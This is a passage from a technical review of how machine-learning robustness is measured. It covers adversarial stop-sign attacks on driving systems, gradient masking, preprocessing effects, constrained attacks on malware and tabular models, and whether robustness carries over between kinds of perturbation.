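or about 2 in 10 million. Now suppose that a miss follows another miss with probability 0.95 and follows a detection with probability 0.075. The detector still misses 60% of frames overall, but the probability of missing all 30 becomes

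$$0.6\times0.95^{29}\approx 0.14$$

or about one in seven. The average miss rate is the same in both cases, while the long gap is about 600,000 times more likely in the second.

Clustering probably would not have turned all the zeros into high violation rates. In the YOLO v3 example, the detector missed the sign in only 9.6% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Even if those misses were fully clustered, the detector could have missed the sign throughout that stretch in at most 9.6% of approaches, which would still be a serious failure rate for a car. The team could have tested the effect of clustering by replaying the filmed sequence of hits and misses instead of reducing it to a rate per band.

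Ten runs per condition are also few. If the true violation rate were 26%, ten runs would produce no violations about 5% of the time. Pooling all 150 runs lowers the violation rate that could be missed this often from 26% to 2%, but this assumes that every attack and speed carries the same risk, which the later experiments contradict.

The paper's tables are not quite consistent on the baseline either. The first shows no violations with a clean sign for any detector at any of the three speeds. A later table, which according to the text includes only cases in which the car never ran a clean sign, omits YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. The omissions make sense, since a car at 35 mph needs about 20 metres to stop and YOLO v2 never detected a clean sign from further away than that. The zeros for those cases in the first table are harder to explain. The finding is best supported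 where the detector picked up the clean sign well before the braking point, as in the YOLO v3 example at 30 mph.

### How many studies tested the whole car?

Few researchers had checked for such a gap. In *SoK*, a survey from the same research group, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) counted 63 attacks and defences in 53 papers on the security of autonomous driving, most of them published between 2017 and 2021. The evaluations of 16 of these (25.4%) included some test of the whole system, and the rest covered only the component. For camera-based object detection, the most heavily studied component, the share with a system-level test was 7.4%. Earlier surveys found system-level tests in all the attack studies on drones and 94% of those on speech and speaker recognition.

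Cost explains part of the difference. Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable car at about $250,000, not including a test site. Simulation is much cheaper, but researchers have to adapt the simulator to each kind of attack. The survey therefore introduced a shared simulation platform and first used it for another test of stop sign attacks, covering three attacks in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. At 10 mph, each attack hid the sign in all or nearly all frames of the 50-frame stretch where it worked best. But two of the attacks caused no violations at any speed, and the third caused them only at 10 mph.

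Speed had opposite effects in the two simulation studies. In the survey's trial, a slow car spent more frames near the sign, where the attack worked best, so the tracker eventually dropped the sign. The redesigned attacks in the 2023 study worked better at higher speeds, because the braking point was farther from the sign. An evaluator who tests only the fastest approach, assuming it is the worst case, could miss the low-speed failure.

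The survey team also compared simulated detection results for one attack with results from 20 physical drives, and the two correlated at 0.75 on average. That supports using the simulator to see how detection changes with distance, but a correlation can be high even if the detector misses the sign more or less often in simulation than in physical drives.

### Closed-loop and on-road tests since then

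Later work contains more tests of complete systems, though they remain a specialised part of the field. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, narrowed 9,748 search results to 1,125 candidates and then to 21 highly relevant papers. These counts aren't comparable with the survey's 25.4%, because the team filtered papers by venue and relevance instead of measuring how many tested only a component.

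Some recent studies explicitly require closed-loop simulation, where each action changes what the car sees next. *AD$^2$* (2026) calls tests on recorded data insufficient and compares driving systems in closed loop with and without attacks. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs from a public competition without changing their code. Attacks meant to stop the car often worked across programs, but attacks on steering could mislead the model without steering the car, because other modules overrode its output. In two of the programs, for example, the car follows its next GPS target if the model's planned path points too far away from that target.

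Such a rule can protect the car from a faulty component, but it can also cause failures. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPS-based rules led to errors in ordinary driving. A system test should therefore include runs without an attack, to show what errors the safeguard causes.

Even in closed-loop tests, averaging the deviation over a whole run can understate an attack whose effect builds up late. Measuring it at a single time step is also unreliable, because that can overstate an attack that causes only a brief deviation. *ReasonBreak* (2026) subtracts the deviation already present in an undisturbed run, then counts an attack as successful only if the average excess over a continuous stretch of time is above a threshold.

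Tests on commercial cars produced a result close to the original zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried attacks on four car models from leading brands. They developed the attacks on publicly available detectors because they could not inspect the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect in any of three runs, and two succeeded in all three, both against the same car model's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred between detectors.

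The team found a possible reason by showing a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute and then driving past the spot. Three of the four models still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could register it. To make a false sign appear, it needs to succeed only once. If there are $m$ such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

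$$P(\text{hidden})=p^m,\qquad P(\text{false sign appears})=1-(1-p)^m$$

With $p=0.5$ and $m=5$, the probabilities are about 3% and 97%, although both attacks have a 50% success rate per moment. When the team applied a version of this calculation to one hiding attack, the attack's average success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. The formula, like the random drops, assumes that misses are independent, so hiding would be easier than the formula predicts if misses cluster.

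Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car model without it also resisted all six attacks tried on it. The test had other limitations. The cars moved at 5 mph on a rooftop car park, and the researchers judged success by the sign shown on the car's display, not by whether the car stopped. They ran each combination three times, so an attack that works half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of failing all three runs.

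Research on physical vehicles often uses ones much smaller than a full-size car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites the stop sign result as a central motivation for its hardware tests. Its vehicles are single-camera research platforms that travel at 1 to 2 metres per second. The tests measure steering deviation, computing load and responsiveness, which show how an attack disturbs the vehicle but not how often a full-size car would crash.

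*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) found the opposite mismatch from the stop sign case. The researchers applied 72 perturbations, such as blur, rain and sensor noise, to camera images and to data from LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. They tested the perturbations first on recordings, then on the car's hardware, and finally on a Volkswagen Passat driving itself along a public street with a 30 km/h limit. Some camera perturbations that looked mild on recordings led to lane departures or collisions on the road. For LiDAR, the loss of detections was more consistent but only weakly predicted which perturbations would make the car fail.

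Differences between the two driving systems on the Passat may explain part of this. The camera system turns each image directly into a steering command, so it has no tracker to smooth over a bad frame. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that camera perturbations often made the steering erratic even when the average error was low. The LiDAR system has separate stages for perception, planning and control, and a lost detection affects the drive only if it changes the planned path.

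The road test also left out perturbations that took too long to compute while the car was moving, including full physical simulations of snow, rain and fog in LiDAR data. The team replaced those simulations with simpler approximations. The results therefore apply to those approximations and to one 450-metre street, which had three curves but no junctions or pedestrian crossings.

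## Can testing at the wrong interface misstate robustness?

Testing at the wrong interface, the point where the perturbation enters, can make a system look more or less robust than it is. An evaluator of an X-ray classifier could alter the image file, the decoded and resized pixels, or a table of measurements computed from them. According to *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), an attacker can more realistically reach the input of the preprocessing software, for example through a compromised camera, than write directly to the classifier's input. Many tests nevertheless perturb the classifier's input.

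### When preprocessing hides the gradient

Many adversarial tests search for a harmful perturbation by following the model's gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast the model's error grows as each pixel gets brighter. The search changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the error, recomputes the slopes and repeats. If the slopes are zero or misleading, a problem called gradient masking, the search fails and the evaluator records the system as robust, even though harmful perturbations still exist and a different search can find them.

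A preprocessing step called thermometer encoding shows how this happens. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.64 and 0.66 both become 1111110000. The encoding's slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, although raising the brightness from 0.69 to 0.71 turns a zero into a one.

The developers of this defence knew that an ordinary gradient search would fail on it, so they designed their own attack. They also trained the network on perturbed images, a method called adversarial training. Under their attack, the network classified 80% of small photographs correctly when each pixel could change by up to 8/256 of the brightness range. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) instead calculated gradients from a smooth approximation of the steps, and accuracy fell to 30%. A network with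 adversarial training but no encoding got 47% right, so the encoding had raised the network's score while making it less robust.

In the developers' own tests, images perturbed to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access to the defended network can reuse those images, so accuracy under the strongest attack can't be higher than 67%, and the 80% figure had to be wrong.

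Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a stalled search, though they warn that the list may not catch every case. An attack that takes a single step may fool the classifier more often than one that takes many, or random guessing may find perturbations that the gradient search missed. The attack may also fail on some images even when the perturbation has no size limit. An attacker could then replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so the attack should always succeed against a working classifier.

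Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and one partially. One of the seven resized and padded each image at random before classification. Its developers had tried attacks tuned to a small set of fixed resizings and reported 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly. They considered it computationally impossible to test over more of the possible resizings. When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients over random resizings, accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

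Evaluators design an adaptive attack for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then re-examined 13 recent defences, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test, and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below what had been claimed.

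Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the 13 defences. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and advised evaluators to include preprocessing in the attack wherever possible. They chose the defences to illustrate different strategies, so we can't infer from the result what share of all defences would fail. But the result does mean that passing an adaptive test is weak evidence of robustness unless the evaluators explain how they fitted the attack to the defence.

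### Pixels that never reach the model

Preprocessing can also mislead evaluators who don't use gradients. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) tests an image classifier with attacks that see only the predicted label. Such an attack tries many slightly different images and uses the ones that change the label to guide its search. But cropping, resizing and compression turn many different images into the same model input, which means that many trials give no new information. Part of the perturbation also falls on pixels that the preprocessing discards, where it has no effect.

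The researchers measured the size of each attack's final perturbation as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. A larger average makes the system look more robust. They tested each pipeline with attacks that ignored the preprocessing and with attacks that accounted for it. The table gives the results for one attack, HopSkipJump, whose average perturbation was 3.6 on the classifier alone.

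| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Reduce colour values to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

For nearest-pixel resizing, simple geometry accounts for the gap. This method keeps about one pixel in 21 and discards the rest. If an attack spreads its perturbation evenly over the large image, the whole perturbation is larger than the part that reaches the model by a factor of

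$$\sqrt{\frac{1024^2}{224^2}}=\frac{1024}{224}\approx 4.6$$

Multiplying the classifier's own score of 3.6 by this factor gives about 16.5, the same as the pipeline's measured score. The pipeline was hardly more robust than the classifier, and its score was higher mostly because it counted perturbation that had no effect.

In the runs that Sitawarin and colleagues plotted, progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the attacks that ignored preprocessing never caught up with those that accounted for it. An evaluator could easily mistake that plateau for the system's true limit. Sitawarin and colleagues also claim that even the weakest attack that accounts for preprocessing beats every attack that ignores it. Their resizing results support this, but with cropping, the weakest attack that accounted for preprocessing needed a larger perturbation (5.8) than the best one that ignored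 it (4.2).

Keeping the preprocessing secret offers little protection, because researchers could identify a common resizing step in publicly hosted models with about 50 queries. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found that most defences for the resizing step were ineffective against an attack that targeted the scaling algorithm and the classifier together.

### The same network on different software

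Preprocessing can change a system's accuracy even when nobody attacks it. Image libraries take different shortcuts when they decode a JPEG, so the same file produces slightly different pixels in each. Resizing functions differ too, and some chips use a different colour format or less precise numbers.

*SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect of these differences on more than 20 models. It trained each image model with one fixed set of software, then tested the model with other decoders, resizing methods, colour conversions and number formats. A standard network, ResNet-50, classified 76.4% of images correctly in its original setup. Changing the decoder lowered its accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, and changing the resizing method lowered it by 0.8 points on average and 1.7 at worst. A different rounding rule inside the network lowered it by 1.2 points. All the mismatches combined lowered it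 by 4.0 points.

The mismatches interacted. Storing numbers in 8 bits lowered ResNet-50's score by only 0.06 points by itself, but by a further 1.09 points when added to the other mismatches. The effects also depended on the task. Changing the decoder had almost no effect on object detection, but the combined mismatches reduced one detector's average precision from 37.4 to 26.7. Reducing numerical precision lowered the scores of the language models in the study by less than half a point on every dataset.

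The combined mismatches reversed the ranking of two networks, Swin-Tiny and EfficientNet-B2. Swin-Tiny led by 81.3% to 80.0% in the original setup but trailed by 76.4% to 76.9% with the mismatches. EfficientNet-B4 stayed ahead of its smaller relative B3, by 81.1% to 79.4%, when both had the mismatches. The paper says B4 fell below B3, but it compares B4's score with the mismatches to the 82.0% B3 scored without them. The combined figures describe a deliberately bad case, and a typical device would probably cause a smaller loss.

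Developers can make a network less dependent on one library by switching between resizing methods at random during training. In *SysNoise*, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with a single method fell from 76.6% to 72.2% when tested with another. With mixed training, accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.4% across all six methods tested.

### Files that nobody could build

A perturbed photograph is usually still a possible photograph. For software, payments or network traffic, an evaluator can easily create an input that no real object could produce. A malware detector, for example, does not read an app as a person would. It converts the app into a list of numbers called features, such as whether the app asks for a certain permission. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write this conversion as

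$$\varphi(z)=x$$

where $z$ is a real object, such as an app, and $x$ is its list of features. A feature-space test adds a change $\delta$ to the list and checks whether the classifier gives a different answer for $x+\delta$. A problem-space test changes the app into a new app $z'$ and runs the classifier on $\varphi(z')$.

For software, $\varphi$ generally cannot be inverted, so there may be no app with the features $x+\delta$. Changing a real app can also alter features that the evaluator did not intend to change. For example, code added to produce one feature may introduce others. These side-effect features, as Pierazzi and colleagues call them, can strengthen the evasion or cancel it.

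The paper requires evaluators to state four constraints on a problem-space test:

- **Available transformations** are the changes an attacker can make. An attacker may be able to add code to an app but not safely remove any.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the object must still do its job. Malware that no longer runs has not evaded anything.
- **Plausibility** means that the object must look normal to a person who inspects it.
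- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change must survive ordinary filtering. One earlier attack only added entries to the file in which an Android app lists its permissions, and a filter that detects unused permissions could undo it.

These constraints make a test more realistic, but they don't always make the system look safer. Pierazzi and colleagues worked with 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018 and evaded both a well-known detector and a hardened version of it, taking only a few minutes per app on average. They also found that the usual feature-space limit on the total change in the features is less relevant to real apps, because a small change may be impossible to make in an app and a large one may be easy.

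Problem-space tests were rare at the time. The paper counted more than 1,600 publications on adversarial machine learning over six years. About 40 of them dealt with malware, and many of those worked only in feature space. The extended version by Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) still describes software as a domain with no clear way to turn features back into a real object.

### Tables whose columns depend on each other

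The same problem affects tables, where one column often determines another. In an invented example, a lender's model awards points to loan applicants according to

$$\text{points}=10+\frac{D}{50}-100R$$

where $D$ is the applicant's monthly debt payments and $R$ is those payments divided by monthly income. The model approves anyone with at least 3 points. An evaluator tests whether changes of up to 5% in $D$ and $R$ can turn a refusal into an approval. Income stays at 4,000 because the employer has confirmed it.

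| Row | Income | Debt payments | Ratio | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,000 | 1,600 | 0.40 | 2.0 | Refuse |
| Only the ratio changed | 4,000 | 1,600 | 0.38 | 4.0 | Approve |
| Ratio and payments changed together | 4,000 | 1,520 | 0.38 | 2.4 | Refuse |

The unconstrained test finds a failure in the second row, but that row is inconsistent because 1,600 divided by 4,000 is 0.40, not 0.38. In any consistent row with this income, $D=4{,}000R$, and the formula reduces to $10-20R$. The model would then approve the loan only if the ratio fell to 0.35, a cut of 12.5%. If the evaluator changes the ratio alone, a cut of 2.5% is enough. The unconstrained test makes the model look five times as sensitive as it is.

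The interface determines whether the second row is possible. If the lender's software calculates the ratio from the other two columns, no applicant can produce that row. If the ratio comes separately from a credit agency, an outdated figure could produce it, and the failure would be real.

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) compared constrained and unconstrained tests of a model that detects network intrusions. They used AURORA, an open-source tool that also calculates a composite score. The model correctly classified 99.3% of 1,000 unaltered records from four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection.

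HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the predictions when it could write any number into any column, but it put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can only hold 0 or 1. When the researchers repaired the rows after each search by rounding numbers where necessary and keeping one category per feature, the share of changed predictions fell to 42.9%.

The 42.9% understates the model's weakness, since A2PM, a method designed to keep its perturbations consistent with the data, changed 89.2% of the predictions. The repairs probably undid many perturbations that had worked. Comparing the 42.9% with the unconstrained result would therefore wrongly suggest that the unconstrained test exaggerated the danger by a factor of almost two. Silva and colleagues suggest enforcing the constraints at every step of the search in future instead of at the end.

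Another attack, which estimates slopes by making small changes to the input, changed none of the model's predictions. The model consists of decision trees, whose output changes in steps, so the slopes were probably zero almost everywhere, as with thermometer encoding. An evaluator who used only this attack would have reported perfect robustness, even though A2PM changed the model's answer on 89.2% of records.

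Even the 89.2% is not a failure rate for real network traffic. The repair step in the constrained tests checks each feature separately, and the researchers leave further constraints on dependencies between features to future work. A row that combined the UDP protocol with a connection reset would pass the check, although UDP has no resets. The researchers also altered rows of a table rather than traffic, so the study does not show that an attacker could send a working attack with those features.

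### Upper bounds, lower bounds and neither

Let $V$ be the set of perturbed inputs that could reach the system under the threat model. The system's true robust accuracy is the share of test cases in which it gives the correct answer for every input in $V$.

A search through the whole pipeline that uses only inputs from $V$ gives an upper bound on that accuracy, because every failure it finds is real but it may miss others. This is also true when preprocessing masks the gradient. The 80% reported for thermometer encoding was a valid upper bound, but it was so loose that it was misleading. Evaluators can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if all of them fail on it. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, the accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but zero under both together.

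A lower bound requires a proof that covers all of $V$. The formal methods in Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 can provide such a proof at the model's input if it covers every input that preprocessing could produce. A proof that also covers inputs preprocessing could not produce is still valid, but it may understate the system's robustness.

A search that allows impossible inputs gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness, because some failures it finds may involve inputs that can't occur, and it may miss real failures. In the intrusion test, the unconstrained HopSkipJump search could choose any row, including all the valid ones, yet it reduced accuracy only to 18.8%, while A2PM reduced it to 11.3%.

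Perturbing the model's input directly, after preprocessing, gives an upper bound on the system's robustness only if some real input produces the perturbed values and the change to that real input is within the threat model's limits. Resizing usually meets the first condition, because an evaluator can construct a large image that shrinks to almost any small one. Reducing colours to 4 bits often doesn't, because its output can't contain changes smaller than one colour step.

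A model's accuracy can be higher or lower with the deployed software than with the training software. A mismatch between the two usually lowers accuracy, but one network in *SysNoise* scored 76.1% with the resizing function used in its training and 76.3% with another library's version of the same method.

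## Does robustness to one kind of perturbation carry over to others?

Robustness to one perturbation often carries over to similar perturbations, but much less reliably to dissimilar ones. This matters because evaluators can test only some of the perturbations a system will meet. To look for carry-over, some researchers train a model against one perturbation, such as blur, and check whether it also handles another, such as noise, better than before. Others test many existing models on both and check whether the same models do well on each. The two methods can lead to different conclusions. If some models resist both blur and noise because they had better training data, scores on the two will be correlated across models, even if training on blur does not improve performance on noise.

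### Corruptions chosen to look unfamiliar

Many methods for improving robustness use data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images. Researchers usually leave the benchmark's own corruptions out of training, but similar alterations can remain. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed this in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* by testing models on motion blur, which none had seen in training. Models trained on geometric changes did much better than the baseline, while models trained on colour changes did not. With geometric changes, the augmentation method overlays several shifted copies of an image, and the result looks blurred.

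The team then measured how close an augmentation method comes to a corruption:

1. Take a network trained without the augmentations under study, and use the numbers in its last hidden layer, $\hat f(x)$, as a description of image $x$.
2. Apply a transformation $t$ to a sample of images and average the change in their descriptions: $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)]$.
3. Average $f$ over many random versions of the corruption to get its position, $\bar f_c$.
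4. Draw a large set $A$ of transformations from the augmentation method and find the one nearest to the corruption:

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\,\lVert f(a)-\bar f_c\rVert$$

The training transformation nearest to a corruption matters more than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which adds bright specks, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost none of it. They also calculated the distance from each corruption to the nearest training transformation for 512 augmentation methods, using a small-image version of ImageNet-C. The rank correlation between this distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with brightness among the exceptions.

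To build ImageNet-C-bar, the team wrote 30 new corruptions and picked the 10 farthest from those in ImageNet-C. Here they measured distance between average positions instead of nearest samples, because they were comparing corruptions with other corruptions. They set the severities so that a baseline network made about as many errors on the new set as on the old one, and fixed the selection before looking at results for any augmentation method.

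The table gives the error rates for four of the methods. AutoAugment uses a learned mixture of common transformations, AugMix layers several simple ones, Patch Gaussian adds noise in square patches, and DeepAugment alters an image's representation inside a neural network. The last column, calculated from the error rates, shows how much of each method's improvement over the baseline remained on the new corruptions.

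| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Change | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | −0.4 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | +0.7 | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | +3.2 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | +7.3 | 13% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | +7.3 | 55% |

Patch Gaussian beat AutoAugment by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but trailed it by 0.9 points on the new set. The change in error alone doesn't show how well a method carries over. Patch Gaussian and the DeepAugment combination both lost 7.3 points, but Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its improvement, while the combination kept more than half. (The combination's figure is approximate, since that model had different training settings from the baseline.)

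Ten corruptions are still a small sample, and the result depends heavily on two of them. Without those two, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, hardly better than the baseline's 57.4%. One of the two is a type of noise that resembles impulse noise, although the distance measure placed it far from ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this may be a failure of the measure. If so, part of the carry-over in the table came from a corruption similar to one already in ImageNet-C.

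Of five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation, three had lower error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, by 2.3 to 3.4 points, and two had higher error, by 0.1 and 1.1 points. ImageNet-C-bar was therefore not harder in general.

### Overlap between corruptions

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* measures carry-over through training. The researchers train three copies of a network: a standard copy $s$ on clean images, and copies $m_1$ and $m_2$ on images half of which have corruption $c_1$ or $c_2$. They define a copy's robustness to a corruption, $R$, as its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlapping score is

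$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{s}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{s}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{s}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{s}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the corruption itself. The score is 1 if the two corruptions are the same and 0 if training on one doesn't help with the other.

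Because the score averages the carry-over in both directions, it doesn't show how they differ. If training on blur brings 60% of the possible benefit against noise, but training on noise brings only 20% of the possible benefit against blur, the pair's score is 0.4. An evaluator whose system was trained on blur needs the 60% figure to judge how much that training helps against noise.

Within ImageNet-C, the noises overlapped strongly, and corruptions that damage texture, such as blur, noise and JPEG compression, overlapped significantly. The researchers split the corruptions into the eight with the most overlap and the other seven. They scaled error rates by those of an older network. Compared with a standard network, four published robust models had scaled error 10 to 22 points lower on the eight but only 5 to 10 points lower on the seven.

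Two corruptions in the study did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. One covers the edges of the image with a uniform border, and the other covers a random square. Three of the four robust models did worse than the standard network on both. DeepAugment had the lowest error on the eight overlapping corruptions, but it raised the scaled error from 53 to 60 on borders and from 63 to 72 on squares. A model can therefore improve on some corruptions and get worse on others. The overlapping score has a minimum of zero, so it can't reflect such a loss.

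### Five reliability measures, more than 500 models

Corruptions are only one family of perturbations. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, compared measures across several families. The Stanford team evaluated 521 models on three image tasks: recognising animals in wildlife photographs, detecting cancer in tissue samples and classifying land use from satellite images. Each model received five scores, all designed so that higher is better and 1 is the best:

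- **In-distribution accuracy** is accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data.
- **Distribution-shift robustness** is accuracy on shifted data divided by in-distribution accuracy, averaged over two natural shifts and a set of mild synthetic corruptions.
- **Adversarial robustness** is accuracy under attack divided by in-distribution accuracy. The attacks can change each pixel by up to 3/255 of the brightness range.
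- **Calibration** is based on the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, on both ordinary and shifted data. A gap of zero scores 1 and a gap of 0.5 scores 0.
- **Out-of-distribution detection** is the average AUC of four methods for telling the task's images apart from unrelated ones.

The holistic reliability score is a weighted average of the five:

$$s_{\text{HR}}=\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i s_i$$

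Corso and colleagues say that the weights should depend on the application, but they used equal weights ($w_i=1/5$) throughout. A model that scores 0.80 on all five measures therefore gets the same overall score, 0.80, as a model that scores 0.95 on four of them and 0.20 on adversarial robustness.

The team sorted the models into seven groups by training method, subtracted each group's average from its models' scores, and calculated the correlations between measures from what remained. For most pairs, $R^2$ was below 0.2, so one measure accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Distribution-shift robustness and calibration were the exception, with a positive correlation on all three tasks. Part of that correlation may come from how the two are defined, because a model that loses accuracy on shifted data but stays confident scores lower on both. Even among distribution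 shifts, accuracy on one shift was a worse predictor of accuracy on another than in-distribution accuracy was.

The correlations could be low even if a training method improves several measures, because they are calculated after subtracting each group's average. If pre-training raises two scores for every model in its group, the subtraction removes that effect. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, funded the study and published a summary of it. According to the summary, almost all training changes improved only one measure, but pre-training on a broad dataset before fine-tuning improved several.

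The technical paper is more favourable to the other methods. Combining several models into an ensemble raised the holistic score by 0.12 on average, compared with about 0.08 for both pre-training and augmentation. Augmentation raised the score mostly by improving calibration, although the summary says it brought no clear improvement in calibration. These figures compare the best model in each group with the best baseline model, so they favour groups with more models.

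Only adversarial training consistently raised adversarial robustness. Other methods improved it less than they improved any other measure. On the cancer task, pre-training raised the holistic score less because the pre-trained models had low adversarial robustness.

A method may not even improve the robustness it was designed for. In the Stanford study, training methods that use information about subgroups in the data were meant to improve robustness to distribution shift, but they did not do so consistently. *RobustRLlib* (2026) tested 16 methods for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, under 44 perturbation settings. It also found that the shifts a method was meant to handle did not fully predict its strengths.

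### Does robustness come with task performance?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that a model becomes robust on a task as it masters that task. If they are right, developers may not need to train for each perturbation separately.

The study tested nine open-weight language models on six datasets, from judging the sentiment of film reviews to graduate-level problems. Each model answered 100 questions per dataset, each in 24 versions. The versions combined two wordings of the prompt, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of meaningless noise (such as replacing spaces with tabs) and two settings for the randomness of the output. A model counted as robust on a question if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions.

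Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On the film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and answered 81% to 94% of the questions consistently. If errors were independent across versions of a question, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 24 versions right only $0.97^{24}\approx48\%$ of the time. The models' errors were therefore concentrated on particular questions rather than spread randomly across wordings.

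The 92.4% comes from 54 combinations of model and dataset, and the datasets differed far more than the models. Average accuracy was 97% on the film reviews and 45% on the graduate-level problems. The result shows that models are more consistent on easy tasks, but is less useful for choosing between two models on the same task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, yet the larger model was robust on 78% of them and the smaller one on 56%.

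Wrong answers also count as robust if they are stable. As further evidence, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite a table-reasoning benchmark that measures robustness differently, by how much a model's score varies on each question. On the benchmark's financial questions, the least accurate of 14 models had the highest robustness score, with an accuracy of 4%.

The experiment gives limited evidence on whether robustness to one perturbation carries over to another, because its main measure pools all 24 versions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that the type of change had little effect on average accuracy, and concluded that the perturbations act as largely interchangeable noise. But a perturbation can leave the average unchanged while turning five correct answers wrong and five wrong answers right. A model that keeps its answers when a question is reworded might still change them when someone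 adds noise.

The result also doesn't cover adversarial perturbations. All 24 versions were meant to preserve the question's meaning, and the researchers chose them without looking for failures. They say their conclusions may not extend to strong attacks, changes of meaning or models that use tools. An attacker could still preserve the meaning and search for a harmless-looking paraphrase that makes the model fail. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 99.9% of its possible paraphrases. It would pass 24 random paraphrases with probability $0.999^{24}\approx0.98$, but someone who tried 2,000 random ones would find a failure with probability $1-0.999^{2000}\approx0.86$.

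Tests of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, fit the claim less well. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 12 kinds of missing, redundant or incorrect information. On a set of professional tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest without perturbations, at 88.0, but its score fell by 46.6% when they were added. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started at 84.0 and lost only 4.4%. This doesn't refute the claim about language models, because missing or false information changes what the agent knows. However, redundant information leaves the correct solution unchanged, and it was the most damaging type on those tasks in the five models analysed in detail.

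Xu and colleagues also checked whether different perturbations caused failures on the same tasks, and found moderate correlations. These were stronger between perturbations from the same source, such as two changes to the user's request, than between perturbations of the same type, such as missing information in the request and in a tool description. For agents, then, the source of a perturbation seems to be a better guide than its type to whether robustness will carry over.

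*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested robot-control models that succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of ordinary runs. All did substantially worse under distribution shifts, and their ranking by robustness did not consistently follow their ranking by ordinary success. The timing of a change can also matter. Matched changes, such as moving an object, had different effects in static tests than in tests where the change happened during the run.

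### Similarity, breadth and attackers

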